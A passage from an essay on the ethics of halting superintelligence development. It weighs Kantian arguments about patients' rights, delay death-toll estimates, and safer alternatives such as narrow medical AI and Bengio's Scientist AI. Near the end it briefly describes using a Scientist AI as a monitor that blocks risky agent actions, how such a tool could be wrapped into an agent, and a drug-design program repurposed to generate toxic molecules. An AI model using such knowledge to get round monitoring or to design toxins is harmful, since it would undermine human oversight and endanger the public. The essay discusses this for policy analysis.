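Critics of Flanigan's position point out that patients can't make an informed choice without good evidence, and that companies would have less reason to pay for large trials if they could sell drugs without them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, argues that approval also gives doctors and patients the confidence to use new drugs at all. So a rule that delays one patient's treatment may help others get treatments that work. This is a good reason not to abolish approval, but it is a less convincing answer to a dying woman who has read the warnings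 and has no other treatment left to try.

Even if Flanigan is right about that woman, her argument works only when the person taking the risk is the one who bears it. She accepts limits on antibiotics because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that harm other people. Her argument would support a patient's right to take a new cancer drug designed by a superintelligence, but not a company's right to build the superintelligence, which would also endanger the farmer in Peru.

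### When force is rightful

Kant also holds that a government may use force only to stop someone from hindering another's rightful freedom (6:231). If a company wrongs the farmer by gambling with her life, a government with authority over the company may stop it, and the company loses nothing it had a right to. If the risk is no worse than that of driving, the ban itself hinders the company's rightful freedom, and the company has a legitimate complaint.

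It is harder to say whether halting AI wrongs the patients it would have helped. For Kant, right concerns how one person's choices affect other people's choices, not their wishes or needs (6:230). Arthur Ripstein, who defends Kant's political philosophy in *Force and Freedom* (2009), gives the example of a man who grows mushrooms in the shade of his neighbour's shed. The neighbour knocks down the shed, and the sun ruins the mushrooms. This harms the man but doesn't wrong him, because he had no right to the shade. On Ripstein's account, I have a right to my body and my property, but not to have the world around me stay favourable to my plans. A patient who loses the prospect of a cure is in the same position as the mushroom grower.

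But in Ripstein's example the neighbour chose to knock down his shed. Suppose instead that he was happy to keep it, the man was happy to pay him for the shade, and an official ordered its demolition for no good reason. Now the man seems to have a complaint of his own. Kant says that the right to freedom includes doing anything to others that doesn't diminish what is theirs (6:238), which ought to cover an agreement that hurts nobody. If a government banned cancer research on a whim, it would be strange to say that it had wronged the researchers but not their patients.

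Patients have a right against baseless bans, but not against justified ones. Suppose the police arrest a kidney thief an hour before a surgeon was due to transplant one of the stolen kidneys. The patient waiting for it may die, and he may have known nothing about the theft. The police still haven't wronged him, because he had no right to a kidney that belonged to someone else. Likewise, if building superintelligence violates people's rights, patients have no right to the benefits.

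Some people will find this too harsh, because the number of patients makes no difference. If the acceptable risk were 0.1%, a government would have the right to stop a project with a 0.2% risk, even if the project might save tens of millions of people a year. A Kantian can reply that having a right to stop the project doesn't make stopping it wise, and that the government still has duties to the sick. Those who think the acceptable risk depends partly on the benefits have a more direct answer, because they would consider what people stood to gain before setting the limit at 0.1%.

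Governments have powers that private citizens lack, but they also do more damage when they misuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Warren Quinn: the police may enter your home on weaker grounds than an ordinary citizen may, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Likewise, a government may be entitled to close a data centre even though a frightened neighbour is not entitled to burn it down. But if the government closes it without good reason, that is worse than vandalism by a private citizen.

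A halt would not use patients merely as means, even if they see it as sacrificing them for everyone else's safety, because the halt would protect people just as well if nobody were ill. By contrast, a government that delayed a cure so that old people would die sooner and cost less in pensions would be using them, because its plan would need their deaths to work. A government would also be using patients if it held back a finished drug to pressure another country into signing a treaty.

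A halt might still fail to respect the sick if the people planning it never considered them. But someone can take the sick seriously and still support a halt. In the comments on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person describes considering this question while his wife was dying. On balance he still favoured caution, even if it meant that people like her would not benefit from AI. He clearly did not treat patients as irrelevant, though he can't speak for other families, and many would surely disagree with him.

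### Five ways to stop

A developer that stops by choice is the easiest case to defend. Quinn describes a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. He allowed the death rather than caused it, even though the neighbour depended on him. An AI company that stops because its work might kill people has at least as good an excuse, and most patients don't yet depend on it for anything. It would need a better excuse if its system were already treating patients, because switching the system off without warning would be like a surgeon leaving in the middle of an operation.

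A state that bans AI development has to show that the development wrongs someone. It should also do more to support other ways of finding a cure, because the ban stops people from using one way to help the sick. This is especially true of states that recognise a right to share in scientific progress.

A treaty that permanently bans superintelligence raises a different problem, which Kant discusses in his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He argues that a group of clergymen may not swear an oath to keep their creed unchanged forever, because no age can bind the next in a way that prevents it from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors. Such an oath would be "a crime against human nature", because human beings are meant to make such progress. Later generations would be entitled to ignore the agreement (8:39).

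AI's builders could fairly quote this against some proposals. By Bostrom's account of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban advanced AI, the computers it needs, and research into better AI algorithms. A treaty that also banned research into whether superintelligence could be made safe would come close to the clergymen's oath, because it would forbid the discovery that might show the treaty was no longer needed.

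Kant's argument is weaker against a ban on building the system itself. He defends people's freedom to criticise what they have been taught, and in the same essay he expects them to obey the law while they argue against it. A treaty that lets people study superintelligence, publish their doubts and campaign for repeal doesn't stop the next generation from changing its mind. Human extinction would, so someone who takes that risk seriously can also use his argument against building the system.

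Kant makes an exception: people might accept a fixed religious order for a short, definite time while they look for a better one, as long as they remain free to point out its faults. A two-year halt to improve safety seems to fit it. But many proposals have no end date. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that a realistic global pause would last until the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Such a pause fits Kant's exception only if people can work towards that agreement and have some chance of reaching it. If every government had to consent, a single one could make the pause permanent by refusing.

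For a woman with six months to live, a five-year pause is as bad as a permanent ban. The difference matters to people who will be alive when the pause ends. If she has a complaint against a pause, it must be that there was no good reason to pause, or that nobody tried to help her in another way.

Withholding a cure that already exists is much harder to justify than halting an AI that might have found one. Suppose an AI has designed a drug and trials show that it works. The government then decides the AI is dangerous, shuts it down and destroys the drug. The reason for stopping the AI, that it might take over the world, doesn't apply to the drug. The government is taking away help that is already available, and if a patient has bought the drug, it is also taking her property. A company that refuses to sell her a drug it owns doesn't violate her rights in this way, though it may fail badly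 in its duty to help her.

A ban can also stop projects that endanger nobody. Suppose a law against training large AI models also stops a university from training a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else. By Kant's test, the government has no right to stop the university, and both the researchers and the patients who were counting on them have grounds to complain. The government's best excuse is that it can't yet tell the safe projects from the dangerous ones. Police who learn that one of twenty parked lorries contains a bomb may hold all twenty while they search them, but they may not hold them for ten years or refuse to search.

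### Six weeks in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its methods for making AI behave as intended. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.1 million people die of all causes in six weeks. Someone who agreed with Andreessen might hold Anthropic responsible for all of them.

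But the model could not have saved people who die during those six weeks, since it would still have been in training. If the delay costs lives, they are the lives of people who will die just before the cures arrive, perhaps years from now, and who would have lived if the cures had come a little sooner. A rough estimate of their number is

deaths = 170,000 × f × d × (1 − r)

Here f is the share of all deaths that the cures would prevent, d is the length of the delay in days, and r is the chance that someone else would deliver the same cures on the original date. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so the figures below are only illustrations.

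| Share of deaths prevented | Delay to the cures | Chance that others deliver on time | Deaths due to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42 days | 0% | 7.14 million |
| 50% | 42 days | 0% | 3.57 million |
| 50% | 4 days | 0% | 340,000 |
| 50% | 4 days | 75% | 85,000 |
| 50% | 4 days | 100% | 0 |

The top figure is correct only if AI would prevent every death on Earth and every cure would be delayed by exactly six weeks for everyone. The second condition is especially unlikely. After a new model is trained, people still have to run experiments, carry out trials and manufacture the drugs, and some of that work could make up the lost time. Another commenter on *The costs of caution* noted that the number of researchers is often not what limits medical progress. If so, getting a country of AI geniuses six weeks later might delay some treatments by much less than six weeks.

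In December 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate doesn't cover cures, which could be delayed by more or less than that, so we can't multiply it by 170,000 and conclude that the delay will lead to between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths. The forecast does suggest that one company can stop for six weeks without slowing the whole field by nearly as much, since its competitors carry on.

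The forecast is also a problem for people who support the delay, because if dangerous AI arrives only two or three days later, the world gains very little time to prepare. Most of the benefit then has to come from what Anthropic does to make its own model safer.

The delay wouldn't have to reduce the risk of extinction by much to save more lives, on average, than were lost by waiting. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of about 0.09 percentage points would offset the highest estimate of 7.14 million deaths, and about 0.001 percentage points would offset the estimate of 85,000. But nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and six weeks of safety work might achieve nothing.

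Whichever estimate is right, Anthropic is delaying its own model, and patients had no right to receive it by a particular date. If a government ordered the same delay, just as many people might die, but the government would also have to show that training the model in December would wrong someone.

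## Can the benefits be had without the catastrophic risk?

Estimates of how many people would die if superintelligence were delayed assume that patients need it for their cures. If researchers could find the same cures about as quickly with safer tools, halting superintelligence would cause few deaths, and nobody would have to choose between protecting the farmer in Peru and helping the sick.

If there are safer ways to find cures, an AI company can choose one of them and help the sick without endangering anyone, just as someone who has promised to be elsewhere on Wednesday can still visit a sick neighbour on Monday. If superintelligence is the only way, a duty to help still doesn't authorise every means, but refusing to build it would leave some patients with no hope.

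Even if a safer route exists, it matters how much slower it would be.

### Narrow medical AI

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays. The best evidence that such systems help patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the second, a program decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot possible tumours.

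Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The researchers were mainly interested in cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 11 fewer cases among some 53,000 women. That difference could easily be chance, but the researchers set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and they did.

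According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial compared cancers rather than deaths, so it doesn't show how many lives the AI saves. Still, the AI provides a real benefit, and it could not take over the world because it only reads mammograms.

### Drugs designed with AI

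New drugs are closer to what the AI companies promise. Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that no existing drug can reverse. The drug company Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug, compared with the usual three to five years.

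In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses of the inhibitor for 12 weeks. They were mainly testing safety, but they also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. That volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo.

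That is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, reports that seven patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems and only 12 of the 18 on the highest dose finished the course.

A larger trial began in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will each take the drug or a placebo for a year. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives October 2029 as the estimated date of the main results. So AI may have saved Insilico two or three years at the start, but finding out whether the drug works is expected to take about three more.

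Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the candidate closest to approval. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* describes two trials, with 693 and 1,108 adults. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30% on an existing drug and 12% on a placebo. US regulators should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

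It is debatable whether AI deserves the credit for the psoriasis drug zasocitinib. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and its head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Psoriasis is also rarely fatal, so the drug is weak evidence on whether narrow AI could provide the life-saving cures that superintelligence might bring.

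Other candidates have failed, including one for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau also reports that AI-discovered drugs do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but may lose this advantage later. Drug Discovery and Development reports that these drugs pass phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, at about the usual rate.

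This matters because most drugs fail in the later phases. By the US regulator's rough figures, 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3. So only 6 or 7 in 100 get through all three. If AI made every drug pass phase 1 and changed nothing else, that number would rise only to between 8 and 10. As of October 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full approval in the United States.

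### What general models add

People who think medicine needs general AI can argue that a narrow program only answers questions scientists have already asked. A general model can read the literature, suggest a question nobody has considered, write the software to investigate it and plan the experiment.

Some recent results support them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general models that designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs could bind to five targets. This skill is useful because many drugs work by binding to a protein, though most molecules that bind to one never become medicines.

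Another system, Co-Scientist, proposed existing drugs and combinations of drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and scientists tested some of them on cancer cells in the laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that human experts guided this work and chose which experiments to prioritise. Killing cancer cells in a dish is also much easier than curing a patient.

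Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's work with six organisations that develop medicines, and its own new programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic also says its model Claude must improve before AI can realise its potential in medicine. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reports that besides speeding up document review, Claude helped scientists shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70% while increasing cell activity tenfold. Slow paperwork is one reason new drugs take so long, though speeding it up does not by itself cure anyone.

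Anthropic also announced in September 2026 that its AI agents had discovered an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement has been contentious. If the finding holds up, it is the sort of discovery Amodei had in mind when he used CRISPR to argue that more talent would speed up biology.

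All this is evidence that general models can do things for science that narrow programs can't, but not that science needs superintelligence, because none of these models is superintelligent. If developers stopped at today's level, scientists could keep using the models they have. No drug developed with a model released this autumn has had time to pass clinical trials, so nobody knows how much medicine could gain from existing AI.

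Stopping at current models would not remove all danger, since a model that helps design medicines may also help someone design a weapon. But AI companies can't treat what these models have achieved as proof that they must build much more powerful ones.

### Could anything less defeat ageing?

The case for superintelligence is strongest for ageing and for diseases that decades of research have failed to cure. Ageing damages the body in many ways, so someone saved from a heart attack may soon die of cancer or dementia. Tools that read medical images better or design drugs faster might never solve this problem. A superintelligence could do the work of millions of excellent researchers, and perhaps find an approach none of them would have thought of.

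Supporters can also accept that trials are slow. Suppose human researchers would cure a certain cancer in 2200, and a superintelligence would find the cure in 2036. Even if testing and manufacturing took ten more years, patients would get it about a century and a half sooner.

The case for risking catastrophe is weaker if less powerful AI could also find the cure. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four in the laboratory and eight in trials and review. AI that sped up the laboratory work tenfold would cut the total to 8.4 years. A superintelligence that sped it up a thousandfold would cut the total to about 8, so patients would get the drug only five months earlier than with the less powerful AI.

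So the case for superintelligence depends on cures that weaker systems would find much later or not at all, or on superintelligence speeding up the trials. Some people in the industry expect much more modest gains than Amodei, who predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* page reports that the head of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade.

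Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will sweep aside every obstacle to curing disease. They are equally critical of people who point out that clinical trials take years but don't go on to ask whether drug testing can become faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work.

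A superintelligence might help with both, and might also pick better drugs, so that fewer trials fail. But governments could start reforming trials now. A company or state that wants faster cures could support that reform without endangering anyone outside the trials.

Some delays would remain even with perfect regulators. To show directly that a drug adds ten years to people's lives, researchers have to wait for people to grow old. They could instead use an early sign of slower ageing, such as a blood test result, but they would first need good evidence that the sign predicts longer life. More intelligence might produce that evidence sooner, though it can't make the people in the study age faster.

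*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, says that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would solve our largest problems. This criticism is fair but demanding, because if anyone could explain how a superintelligence would cure ageing, we might not need one to do it. The chapter also argues that we would need a system that is good at particular human problems and can solve them in time, rather than the most intelligent system possible. Its doubts about whether current methods can lead to general AI look weaker after the progress of 2026.

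So it is reasonable to hope that superintelligence could defeat ageing, but there is no good evidence that only superintelligence could. That hope may matter a lot to a patient who will die in ten years, but it is a weak reason for the farmer to accept a danger she can't escape.

### Designs meant to be safer

Some researchers want to keep much of the scientific benefit while giving up the most dangerous kind of system. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without acting in it. Most companies are instead building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions.

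One main part of the Scientist AI would generate theories that might explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer was. A researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, then run the experiment herself. Bengio also wants to use such a system as a guard on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high.

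The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a related proposal the same year in *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Tool AI, as he calls it, would lack at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes extremely well but is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train and run models, so that nobody builds a system with all three.

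One objection is that these systems would be slower. An agent can run thousands of steps overnight, while a tool has to wait for someone to read its answer and decide what to do next. They might also be weaker. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outperform tools because they can choose what to learn and which experiments to try. If he is right, companies that build only tools will lose customers to companies that build agents.

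These are good reasons to expect companies to avoid safer designs unless governments require them. They don't show that the safer route fails, because a duty to help the sick allows a slower method.

The more serious objection is that the designs may not be much safer. Someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by connecting it to a simple program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal, then carries out that action. The answers themselves can also be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A nerve agent couldn't kill everyone, but a similar program for viruses might help someone start a terrible pandemic.

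So a narrow system can still be dangerous, and a company that gave up superintelligence to build a virus designer might not have reduced the danger at all. But many useful narrow systems, such as the mammography program, carry no catastrophic risk. Most of the dangerous ones could cause a catastrophe only if a person misused them, and governments can restrict who has access. An agent with its own goals might cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. We don't yet know whether a Scientist AI could match agents at research, and the industry spends far more on building agents than on answering that question.

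### Who would receive the abundance

The case that we need superintelligence is weaker for material abundance than for cures. There is no cure for Alzheimer's disease today, but food, clean water and malaria drugs already exist, and people go without them mostly because they are poor.

In 2025 the World Bank estimated that about 800 million people were living on less than $3 a day. If each of them needed another dollar a day, the total would be $292 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of 1% of what the world produces. Delivering the money would cost extra, and war or corrupt officials would sometimes prevent it, but the world is already rich enough to pay.

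There is also good evidence that giving money to poor people saves lives. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Michael Walker and colleagues studied payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen Kenyan villages. Infant deaths fell by nearly half. Mosquito nets and childhood vaccines save lives cheaply too, and the programmes that provide them could use more money.

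Superintelligence might produce far more wealth, but it would go first to the people who own the systems, and the farmer isn't one of them. If AI also did the work that she and her neighbours now sell, she could end up poorer even as the world became much richer. Governments could tax the companies and share the proceeds, but those best placed to do so are in rich countries, which spend little of their wealth on poor people abroad.

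Defenders of growth rightly point out that economic growth has lifted far more people out of poverty than aid has, above all in China, and that if the world became ten times richer, giving away the same small share would provide ten times as much. However, poor people in China gained largely because employers wanted their labour, and employers may not want poor people's labour in an economy run by superintelligence. Growth from safer technology would also help the poor, so wanting growth doesn't require taking the most dangerous route to it.

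### What would show that there is no safer route

To show that superintelligence is the only way to get the cures, its builders would need evidence for all of the following:

- Narrow programs and existing general models stop leading to better treatments, even when scientists have enough money and data to use them well.
- More powerful general systems find treatments that weaker ones miss when both have the same data and laboratory time, and those treatments work in patients.
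- The main obstacle is a lack of ideas, so faster trials and better access to existing drugs would achieve little.
- Serious, well-funded attempts to build non-agentic or limited systems fail because the limits that make them safer also make them useless for the research.
- Waiting would not make superintelligence much safer, so building it later with better precautions is not a real alternative.

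The evidence so far doesn't establish any of these. General models are improving quickly, which somewhat supports the idea that more powerful ones will find treatments that weaker ones miss. But their best medical results come from laboratories rather than patients. AI-designed drugs have moved slowly through trials, which suggests that a lack of ideas is not the only obstacle and may not be the main one.

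The builders are most likely to be right about ageing, but the evidence on ageing will also take longest to arrive. Some evidence on ordinary diseases will come fairly soon. Besides the rentosertib results due in 2029, two trials of an asthma drug that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI, each planned for 786 people, should report in late 2028 or early 2029. If these drugs work, they will strengthen the case that medicine can advance without superintelligence, but if they fail, it will still be unclear whether a more intelligent system would have chosen better ones.
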